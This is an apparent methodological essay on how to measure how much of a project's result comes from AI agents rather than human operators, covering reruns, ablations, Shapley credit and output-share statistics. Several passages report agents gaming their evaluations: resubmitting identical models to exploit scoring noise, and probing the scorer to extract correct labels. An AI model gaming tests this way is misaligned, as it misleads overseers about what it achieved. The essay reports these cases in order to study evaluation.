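Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. It equals the product of the two coders' shares for each label, summed over all labels. If both coders label about 72% of messages as approvals and give the rest one other label, chance agreement is about 0.60. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

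Two coders can reach a good kappa and still disagree on the messages that matter. Suppose a second coder labels the 40 messages exactly as the first did, except for labeling all three hints as approvals. Observed agreement is 37 out of 40, chance agreement is about 0.63, and kappa is 0.80, although the second coder has missed nearly everything that improved the app. The coders should therefore compare their lists of hints, corrections and takeovers item by item.

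*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows how to keep a second coder blind. The coder judged whether an agent's behavior called for a person to step in, using 60 episodes in shuffled order, and was never told which version of the agent had produced each one. A wish to see improvement therefore could not affect the labels. The coder's labels agreed with those from the study's automated rules at a kappa of 0.921. The drop in interventions was 87% under the automated rules and 81% under the blind coder's labels.

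Other attempts have gone much worse. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same instructions to mark where somebody should have intervened among 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. The pairwise kappas were 0.349, 0.092 and −0.181, the last worse than chance. The first study probably did better because it had explicit rules for what counts as a failure.

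*FLUID* (2026), which studies people guiding other people through practical tasks, calls an instructor's remark necessary if the learner would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information, and optional if the learner would have managed anyway. This distinction is useful, but whoever applies it has to imagine what would have happened without the remark. For agent runs, it is safer to record what the operator did. A rerun without the intervention can then test whether it was necessary.

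Luthra and colleagues checked their coding, with mixed results. The two automated raters agreed closely, with kappas of at least 0.86, but both were the same model with differently worded prompts, so they could make the same mistakes. On a sample of 60 messages that deliberately included hard cases, two people agreed with the automated labels with kappas of 0.44 and 0.48, and with each other at 0.47. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring labels, such as idea and decision. Their initials, ET and GL, match those of two of the study's authors, so they probably knew what result the team hoped for. One person also checked 13 randomly chosen decisions along with everything linked to them, and upheld 8. This test was strict, since one wrong link failed the whole chain. Two models from another company upheld 84% and 87% of a much larger sample. "About a third" is therefore a better summary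 of the scientist's share of decisions than any of the exact percentages.

### What the log leaves out

A transcript doesn't show whether someone watched the agent for three hours and chose not to interfere. Yet success under supervision is weaker evidence that the agent can work alone, because the person would have stepped in if something had gone wrong. Silent watching also seems to be common among skilled users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often, which would be hard to do without watching the work.

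Records from outside the chat can fill part of this gap. Kalinin and colleagues want instruments to record logins and logouts, and to list time spent thinking or waiting separately from idle time. A project with a live dashboard can record when somebody has it open. At Brookhaven, the ordinary control console stayed available throughout, and people supervised the motors and detectors on another screen. A command typed into the console would appear among the 4,794 messages only if somebody mentioned it.

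Complete logs capture sensitive material, including passwords, unpublished ideas and remarks about colleagues, and they show how long each person spends on each task. Kalinin and colleagues propose keeping operators' identities inside the facility, where they are useful for training, and replacing them with pseudonyms in shared data. Luthra and colleagues have released only a sanitized excerpt of their audit record, with the rest available on request if the facility's security policy allows. Anthropic used software to classify its users' sessions and reported the totals, which protects the users but prevents outsiders from checking a label against the conversation. Baumann and colleagues could publish whole sessions because the developers had agreed to it, but people who agree to that are probably not typical.

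Privacy also affects how complete the log is. An operator who expects a manager to use the log in a performance review may give the next hint by phone, where it won't be recorded. Before launch, the team should agree who may read the full log and for what purpose, and rule out using it to rank staff.

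## Rerunning the work without human help

To find out whether the dictation agent would have thought of adding street noise without the engineer's hint, someone has to rerun the work and withhold the hints.

A hands-off rerun repeats a run from fixed starting conditions with no interventions. An ablation is a narrower experiment that removes one component to see how much the result depends on it. Both estimate a counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between the result obtained and the result without a given contributor.

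### Six designs, from strongest to weakest

The more human help a rerun removes, the better it supports the claim that the agent needed none. In a hands-off rerun, the engineer restores the folder whose hash went to a colleague on launch day, deletes any notes the agent kept, uses the same model version and computing budget, and sends no messages. If the error rate falls to 10% again, the agent needed none of the 40 messages. If it doesn't, something in the messages mattered, but the engineer can't tell what. The rerun can also fail for mundane reasons, since the agent would halt at its first request for permission, or later when the disk filled up. The engineer should grant the permissions and install the larger disk before launch, and report having done so.

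In a slightly weaker design, a script replies "continue" whenever the agent stops or asks something. This prompts the agent to keep working without telling it anything about speech recognition, so the comparison separates the effect of the engineer's knowledge from the effect of getting any reply at all. Even "continue" gives the agent a little information, because an agent that has just declared the job finished can infer that someone expects more.

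Next, the engineer can remove one kind of help at a time. They might keep the approvals and the correction but leave out the hints, then restore the hints and leave out the correction. This shows which help mattered, but the agent still has some help in every run. It can also understate a hint's importance, because if either of two hints would have led the agent to the same fix, leaving out just one changes nothing.

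The other designs keep the human help and change part of the AI system. Putting a weaker model in the same scaffold tests how much the result depends on the model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the result probably came mostly from the scaffold and instructions, which people usually wrote. If it does much worse, the original model's ability mattered, though the human help may have mattered too.

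Freezing the self-modification step can test only claims of self-improvement. In the frozen system, the original version of the agent makes every change, even after it has produced improved versions. Any advantage of the unfrozen system therefore comes from improvements that build on each other.

In random search with equal computing power, a simple program picks changes at random, keeps those that help, and uses as many processor hours as the agent did. The comparison isolates the value of the agent's choices, but it is the weakest of the six as a test of autonomy because people design the evaluator and the list of possible changes for both the program and the agent. It costs little to run, and a similar comparison would help settle how much Karpathy's autoresearch needed a language model.

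### Freezing the self-modification step

The best-known experiment with a frozen arm is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a workable way to build one until capable language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score.

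The experiment started with one simple coding agent that could run shell commands and view or overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers with few offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's logs and suggested one improvement. The parent then wrote that improvement into its own code, producing a new agent that the program scored on a benchmark. Every new agent that could still edit code joined the archive. The underlying language models never changed, so all the gains came from the scaffold, the code around those models.

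The team used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
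| No open-ended exploration: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without self-improvement still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Roughly 60% of the improvement therefore needed only an unchanging agent that kept editing code and a benchmark that scored the results. Removing the archive reduced the gains much more, to 3 points on one benchmark and none on the other, which makes the archive the most valuable component in this table. Zhang and colleagues designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system can't edit either.

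Comparing these versions shows which parts of the program matter, but none of them removes any human help, because they all include the same people's decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the language model inside the best agent. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on that benchmark raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The team takes both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot gains are too small to support that.

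Later systems have changed different parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. In the original design, people wrote the suggestion step and fixed it in advance. The most direct successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), puts the code that proposes improvements into the same editable program as the code that solves tasks. The new system roughly matched the old one's gains on Polyglot. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the earlier system struggled unless people customized it. When the team moved evolved agents to a new job, grading math solutions, an ablation traced nearly all the benefit to the part that makes improvements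 rather than the part that solves tasks. This is better evidence of learning to improve than the 2025 experiment offered.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls such systems "fully open-ended", but *Hyperagents* is more cautious. In its main experiments, the tasks, language models, scoring and rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

### Removing the starting directions

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project that did vary human guidance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the examples. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred.

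The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained with weak help − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, or 800 agent-hours. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

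Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports these results as 23% and 97%. It adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents beat two people who were adapting existing methods, but the comparison doesn't show how much the agents depended on human help, since they started with the researchers' baseline code and ready-made functions for training and running models.

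In another comparison from the same project, the team ran nine agents with assigned starting directions and nine without. Each direction was different and deliberately vague. The agents with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The headline result of 0.97 comes from these agents.

To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and measured how evenly the agents spread across them. Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." The ablation indicates that this role raised the score, but it tested only one team of nine agents in each condition.

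This doesn't show that people had to supply the directions. A script could assign vague directions from a list, though Wen and colleagues describe no test of that. They did have Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much worse results. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few approaches, and many that sounded good didn't work.

A follow-up in August found no benefit from giving agents more specific direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including deceiving users and flattering them. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. It started 30 runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.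 The two groups did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The two projects probably disagree because variety mattered in only one of them. In the August project, agents that explored more widely did not score higher. On flattery, 98% of the methods followed the same published approach, and the agents still made progress. Directions that spread agents out are little help on a problem like that. The August comparison also tests only whether a person needs to pick the starting point. Chen and colleagues note that it "does not test whether human ideas help," because both groups began by reading a survey of the human literature.

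### Changing who chooses the experiments

In both projects the agents chose what to try and wrote the code, so a good score could reflect good ideas or good programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8 with the same instructions, writes and runs the code. Monitoring models reject descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. They also reject reports in which the Coder offers advice.

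Human experts used the same Coder as the models, so a person or a model could fill the same role. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight AI research tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The tasks ranged from selecting training data to making a model resist hostile prompts. Every attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 processor, and each of 20 models made six attempts per task.

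The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was very probably more efficient than the best experts on these tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the seven tasks both models would attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 1.68. Its interval includes 1, so it may not have been more efficient than the experts.

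When OpenAI's o1, a weaker model, was the Researcher with the same Coder, it got a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 7% of its processor time to match its final score. A strong Coder evidently can't make up for a Researcher that picks poor experiments. Older models such as o1 often just tuned numerical settings on the first solution that worked.

Jaffe and Sherburn give good evidence that current models can choose experiments without human advice once they have a problem and a score. They don't test whether models can choose the problem, since people chose it for every task.

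### How reruns go wrong

A rerun without human intervention can still contain plenty of human advice, because advice written into the instructions before launch, such as Karpathy's pointer to modded-nanogpt, doesn't count as an intervention. Less obviously, the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt for suggesting improvements includes warnings that seem to be lessons from runs that went wrong. It warns against endless loops and against forcing the agent to use particular tools. The prompt also gives the suggesting model the benchmark's private tests for a problem the agent failed, although the coding agent never sees them.

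Wen and colleagues report that during development they dropped a fixed workflow because agents did better without one, and gave every agent a local copy of the others' findings after two kinds of remote search had worked less well. Even the nine agents without starting directions benefited from those decisions.

When this problem occurs, the number of recorded interventions falls from run to run while the instruction file grows. Warnings in the file often match errors in earlier logs. The operator can measure the effect by rerunning the work with the first saved version of the instructions and again with the last.

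The most common mistake is doing too few reruns, because they are expensive. Suppose the engineer does five reruns, replacing every message with "continue", and the final error rates are 13.6%, 13.5%, 11.4%, 13.7% and 13.3%. In the third, the agent used background noise without the engineer suggesting it. The average is 13.1%, compared with 10.0% in the original run, which puts the value of the engineer's messages at 3.1 points. A single rerun could have given 3.6 points or 1.4, depending on luck. The original run needs repeating too, since its result may also have been lucky.

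The minimum number of runs for a comparison depends on how easily chance could produce the same result. If the messages made no difference, three runs with them and three without could be ranked in 20 equally likely ways, only one of which puts the three runs with messages on top. With two runs of each kind, the two with messages would rank highest by chance one time in six.

With too few repeats, a study may not show whether a difference in scores comes from a change in conditions or from ordinary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' set-up one at a time, with a single run for each condition. The score on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum where agents shared results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey of earlier work. The two starting scores differ by 6.1 points, about as much as the score fell without the forum. Chen and colleagues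 call these results only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The version without self-improvement scored 28.0%, far below that range, so self-improvement probably helped. But they report only one score for that version, and no repeats on SWE-bench, where a run takes about two weeks.

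Picking the best of many noisy results biases the score upward, which can look like progress. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score barely changed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents' best score is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the luckiest would still score about 5 points above average. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score.

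Agents can also fail to account for chance in their own experiments. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The evaluator is a subtler problem because it can reflect human judgment even when nobody sends a message. Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove shortcuts from their tests. They chose the chat task for the search because agents had found ways to do well on the math and coding tasks without solving the intended problem. Some agents still extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

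If the agents' success depends on such a carefully prepared score, their methods should work less well where the score no longer applies. The best method carried over to the math and coding tasks, but another worked only on math. The team also tried one of the top methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's preferences well enough, so the failure may be due as much to their attempt as to the method.

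Jaffe and Sherburn tested this dependence by withholding the scoring function and the validation data on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score badly. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human baseline also came from experts who had the scoring function, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, one would expect a drop of about half if a good part of the agents' apparent independence came from a scoring function that people had written for them.

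When the score consists of human opinions, a rerun without human help still depends on human judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, counting as correct whichever one experienced researchers had preferred. They estimate that human researchers agree with those answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. An agent that improved its proposals against such a score would be using human judgment in every round, even if nobody helped it during the run.

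### Testing a setting nobody uses

People who work with agents every day may consider such a rerun irrelevant, because they would never leave an agent alone for 20 hours with a script that sends "continue". An agent built to consult a colleague may do badly without one, and the rerun would then measure how it handles conditions it wasn't built for. The operator would also have written fuller instructions at the start if they had known they couldn't answer questions later.

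For a better rerun, the instructions can come from a colleague who knows the field but hasn't seen the original run's log, because the operator already knows which hints worked. The team can then freeze the instructions before launching the unattended run.

Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on what is being claimed. If the claim is that an engineer and an agent together cut the error rate by four points, it doesn't need a rerun without human help. But a claim that the agent did it autonomously is about the agent working alone, so it needs the rerun even if people rarely use agents that way. Forecasts in which a laboratory runs thousands of agents at once also assume that most of them work without a person to consult.

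Experimenters can sometimes check how much an artificial set-up distorts the result. Jaffe and Sherburn worried that separating the Researcher from the Coder might hide some of a model's ability, so they let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did both and 0.84 when the jobs were separated. The ratio of 1.05 has an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so there is no sign that the separation lowers the multiplier, but a moderate reduction is still possible. Chen and colleagues instead limit their claims. Their human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, so the team doesn't treat the agents' higher scores as a direct win. It interprets them as support for a division of labor in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

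A failed rerun shows that the agent needed something it had received from the operator, but another model might have been able to provide it. Before concluding that the job needed a person, the engineer could let a second model read the agent's progress reports and offer advice. If the error rate then falls to 10%, the agent needed advice, but the advice didn't have to come from a person.

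## Dividing credit when both contributions were needed

A rerun shows how a project would have gone without one contributor, but the difference in results may not equal that contributor's share of the credit. Suppose the dictation engineer and the agent have been teaching the app to obey voice commands. The app's score is the percentage of test commands it carries out correctly, and the engineer has measured it in four conditions, or arms.

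| Who worked on the app | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Engineer alone | 30 |
| Agent alone | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

Together, the engineer and the agent raised the app's score by 60 points, from 20 to 80. Without the agent the score would have been 30, so the agent gets credit for 50 points, or 83% of the gain. Without the engineer it would have been 50, so the engineer gets credit for 30 points, or 50%. These credits add up to 80 points, more than the total gain. The engineer could instead measure how much each contributor alone improves the untouched app. That gives the agent 30 points and the engineer 10, and leaves 20 points unassigned.

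Each of these figures is a correct counterfactual contribution. The two methods differ only in whether the other contributor is present. A vendor could truthfully credit the agent with 83% of the gain and a skeptic could truthfully credit it with 50%, so "the AI did 80%" is ambiguous unless the writer states the comparison.

The difficulty comes from the 20 points that appear only when both take part. If the contributions added up, the joint score would be 60, and both methods would give the agent 30 points and the engineer 10. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) uses the building of a brick wall to explain the problem. When both workers lay bricks, counting each one's bricks is a fair way to compare what they did. When one worker lays all the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the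 volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. He concludes that when causes interact, nobody can divide a single result into amounts due to each cause.

When contributions overlap, as with two hints that lead to the same fix, measuring a contribution by removing it gives a smaller figure than measuring it by adding it alone. If the engineer and the agent mostly knew the same tricks and scored only 55 together, removing the agent would lower the score by 25 points and removing the engineer would lower it by 5. Adding the agent alone would still raise the score by 30, and adding the engineer alone would raise it by 10.

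### The Shapley value

The usual way to make the credits add up is to average over the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the amount that player is expected to add on joining a group in random order. *n* is the number of contributors, v(S) is the score that a group S reaches, and |S| is the number of members in S. Contributor *i* gets:

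value of *i* = sum, over every group S without *i*, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. With two contributors there are only two orders, so each difference gets a weight of one half:

agent = ½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 40

engineer = ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 20

The agent gets two thirds of the gain and the engineer one third. *SAVOIR* (2026), which uses the method to credit single remarks in a conversation, lists four attractive properties. The credits add up to the total gain. Contributors who add the same amount to every group get equal credit, and one who never changes the score gets none. If there are two tests, each contributor's credit for both is the sum of its credits for each. Shapley notes that his value is the only one that satisfies simple conditions of this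 type.

The result still depends on choices that the formula leaves open, such as the scale. Shapley points out that using a single number for a group assumes that all its members measure worth on the same scale. In the example, that number doesn't reflect whether the new version drains the battery. Even with the same test, the engineer could instead measure the factor by which each contributor reduced failures, which fell from 80 in a hundred to 20. The same averaging, done on logarithms so that factors add up, then gives the agent 62% instead of 67%.

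Another choice is to weight both orders equally. Real projects usually happen in one order, and here the engineer came first. Counting only that order would give the engineer 10 points and the agent 50. Averaging the two orders is a convention for treating the engineer and the agent alike, and it doesn't describe what happened.

The list of contributors matters more than either of these, and changing it changes the shares even when the four scores stay the same. Shapley's first example is a landlord who owns a cornfield but doesn't work, and peasants who work but own no land. If every peasant adds the same amount to the crop, his formula gives the landlord half of it. The owner of the processors in an AI project is in a similar position. If nobody could get past 20 points without the processors, adding their owner to the list gives the owner 44% of the gain and cuts the agent's share from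 67% to 36%. If the owner is left out and the agent is listed as two programs, a planner and a coder that are useless apart, the AI share rises from 67% to 72%.

The engineer's third also leaves out choosing the goal and writing the test, because all the arms share those decisions.

Researchers can apply the formula more easily to teams of only AI agents, because any member is easy to remove. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores subsets of a three-agent team on medical questions. The experiment deliberately uses agents whose work doesn't interact, and in that case averaging over orders gives the same answer as subtraction. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives the full formula, but in practice credits each worker agent with the drop in reward when that agent is removed. In the voice-command project, this shortcut would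 give 50 and 30 again.

### When nobody can run the human-alone arm

Testing every combination of contributors takes four arms for two contributors, eight for three and 1,024 for ten, and each arm needs several repeats. The human-alone arm is often the hardest to run. An engineer who has read the agent's solution can't forget it, some jobs would take a person years, and people may refuse to take part.

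METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into such refusals in a trial with 57 software developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably deterred people too. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

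This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is, because the tasks where it helps most never enter the comparison. Among developers who had also taken part in an earlier trial, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

The human-alone arm may also fail to isolate the human's contribution. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that AI can influence goals, constraints and intermediate judgments through its suggestions and questions. If an engineer has picked up some of the agent's ideas after working with it for a month, the human-alone score would include part of the agent's contribution.

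When the engineer-alone arm is missing, the engineer can still report a range. Suppose the other three scores are known, and the engineer working alone would surely have scored between 20 and the agent's solo score of 50. The agent's Shapley value is then between 30 and 45 points, or 50% to 75% of the gain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the engineer could have done alone, and a single percentage would hide this uncertainty.

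### A share of output and a share of progress

Most projects never run the arms. Their operators instead report shares of output, such as the percentage of the code that AI wrote. Such figures can exaggerate progress because a project also includes work that AI doesn't speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, five for coding and five for deciding what to build and checking that it works. An agent that makes the coding eight times faster cuts the coding to 37.5 minutes and the total to 5.625 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 (p = 0.5, s = 8). Even if the coding took no time, the other five hours would limit the speed-up to 2.

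The formula also shows that, in this example, extending the agent's speed-up to more of the work helps more than making its coding even faster. Doubling its coding speed again, to sixteen times, raises the overall speed-up only from 1.78 to 1.88, while extending the original eightfold speed to three quarters of the work raises it to 2.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of AI research, with one quantity for the share of tasks that AI can do at all and another for how efficiently it does them.

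Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between the two parts of the work, which *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) considers out of date even for computers. People also change what they do when one part gets faster. For example, they might build three rough versions of a feature instead of holding a long meeting about which one to build. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) keeps the law's basic structure for AI-assisted work but treats novelty as the part that doesn't speed up. How much such bottlenecks limit the gain depends on whether extra code can replace other work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that eight times as much code would produce about 2.8 times as much research if code can partly replace other work, but only twice as much under a strict bottleneck.

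Evidence from software development suggests that the bottlenecks are strong. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the effects were smaller at each successive step toward a finished product.

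| Measure | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If AI gets credit for all output above the level reached without the tools, it accounts for 94% of the lines of code but only 23% of the releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and any value below 1 means that they complement each other. When contributions complement each other, crediting each one with the output that would be lost without it assigns more than 100% of the credit.

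The study is observational, so developers who adopted the tools may have been about to become busier anyway, although the two groups showed no sign of diverging before adoption. It also measures quality only indirectly. A release made with AI might be better than one made without it, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined.

### Shares set by judgment

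Many teams will ask the people involved to estimate the AI's share. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, tested how such judgments depend on who made the contribution. They asked 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to imagine writing a document with a partner, who was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. Participants then used a seven-point scale to say who should be named as author after various contributions. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

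| Partner's contribution | Average score, AI partner | Average score, human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes an equal part of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the whole text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave the AI less credit than a human colleague for nearly every contribution. On average, they rated an AI that wrote an equal part of the text as a secondary author, but a colleague who did the same as an equal author. The gap was not statistically significant for adding new ideas, checking facts or combining notes into a coherent text. An AI that offered recommendations or a complete text unasked got slightly more credit than a colleague who did so, but these differences were not significant either.

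Some participants said that a person had to prompt the AI, take responsibility for the text and decide to publish it. Others saw the AI as a tool, or thought that effort should count. These may be good reasons to give the AI less recognition, but they have little to do with how much its contribution changed the result. If a team asks its members for "the AI's share", their answers will mix how much recognition the AI deserves with how much it changed the result, and the figure will probably be lower than a colleague would have received for the same work. A company that sells agents has an obvious motive to overstate the AI's share.

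The survey can't supply a correction factor. A gap of half a point on an authorship scale doesn't translate into a percentage of a test score, and the participants, all from one company, judged single, imaginary contributions to written documents. Still, a team can reduce the bias by asking its judges to rate a list of contributions without telling them which came from the agent. The estimates would still be opinions, and the team should label them that way.

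### Four scores or one percentage

Even a carefully calculated percentage can leave out what readers most need to know. For example, the agent's Shapley share is two thirds in all three of these invented projects.

| Neither | Human alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

In the top row, removing the person halves the final score. In the bottom row, removing the person doesn't change the score, yet the person still gets a third of the credit because they could do much of the work alone. Anyone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended should treat these projects very differently, but the percentage doesn't show the difference. Lewontin made the same complaint about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that statisticians attribute to genes. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change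 completely when the environment changes. He wanted geneticists to study the full table of what each combination of genes and environment produces, and the four arms are a small version of such a table.

A percentage does have practical advantages. Research groups can compare it across projects whose scores use different units, and plot it over time. Some decisions, such as splitting a bonus or a prize, require dividing a fixed sum, and a rule chosen in advance is fairer than a negotiation afterwards. The attribution label proposed by He and colleagues includes the proportion of AI-made work, but only in broad bands such as "Primarily AI-generated". If a report gives only the four scores, readers will calculate their own percentages, and many will pick the comparison that suits them.

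I would publish the four scores and add a percentage only if somebody needs one, stating the rule used to calculate it, as in "The agent's Shapley share of the 60-point gain was 67%." I would also report the uncertainty in the scores, because the extent to which the engineer and the agent needed each other is less certain than the credit either gets. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 3 points, the agent's 40 points also have a standard error of 3. The 20 points that appeared only when both took part have a standard error of 6, so their 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32.

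## Counting the choices made before and after the run

The result of a run can depend heavily on human work even if nobody intervened during it. In the voice-command project, the four scores can't show how much the engineer's choice of goal and test contributed, because all the arms shared it. A hands-off rerun has the same limitation because it starts from the folder the engineer prepared. After the run, somebody still has to decide which result to use, check it and perhaps repair it.

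### Search spaces, hints and tests

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measures how much the preparation matters in code evolution. In this popular technique, a language model writes programs, a test scores them, and the model then tries to improve on some of the earlier ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds this way. The paper compares ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score, and has it write more.

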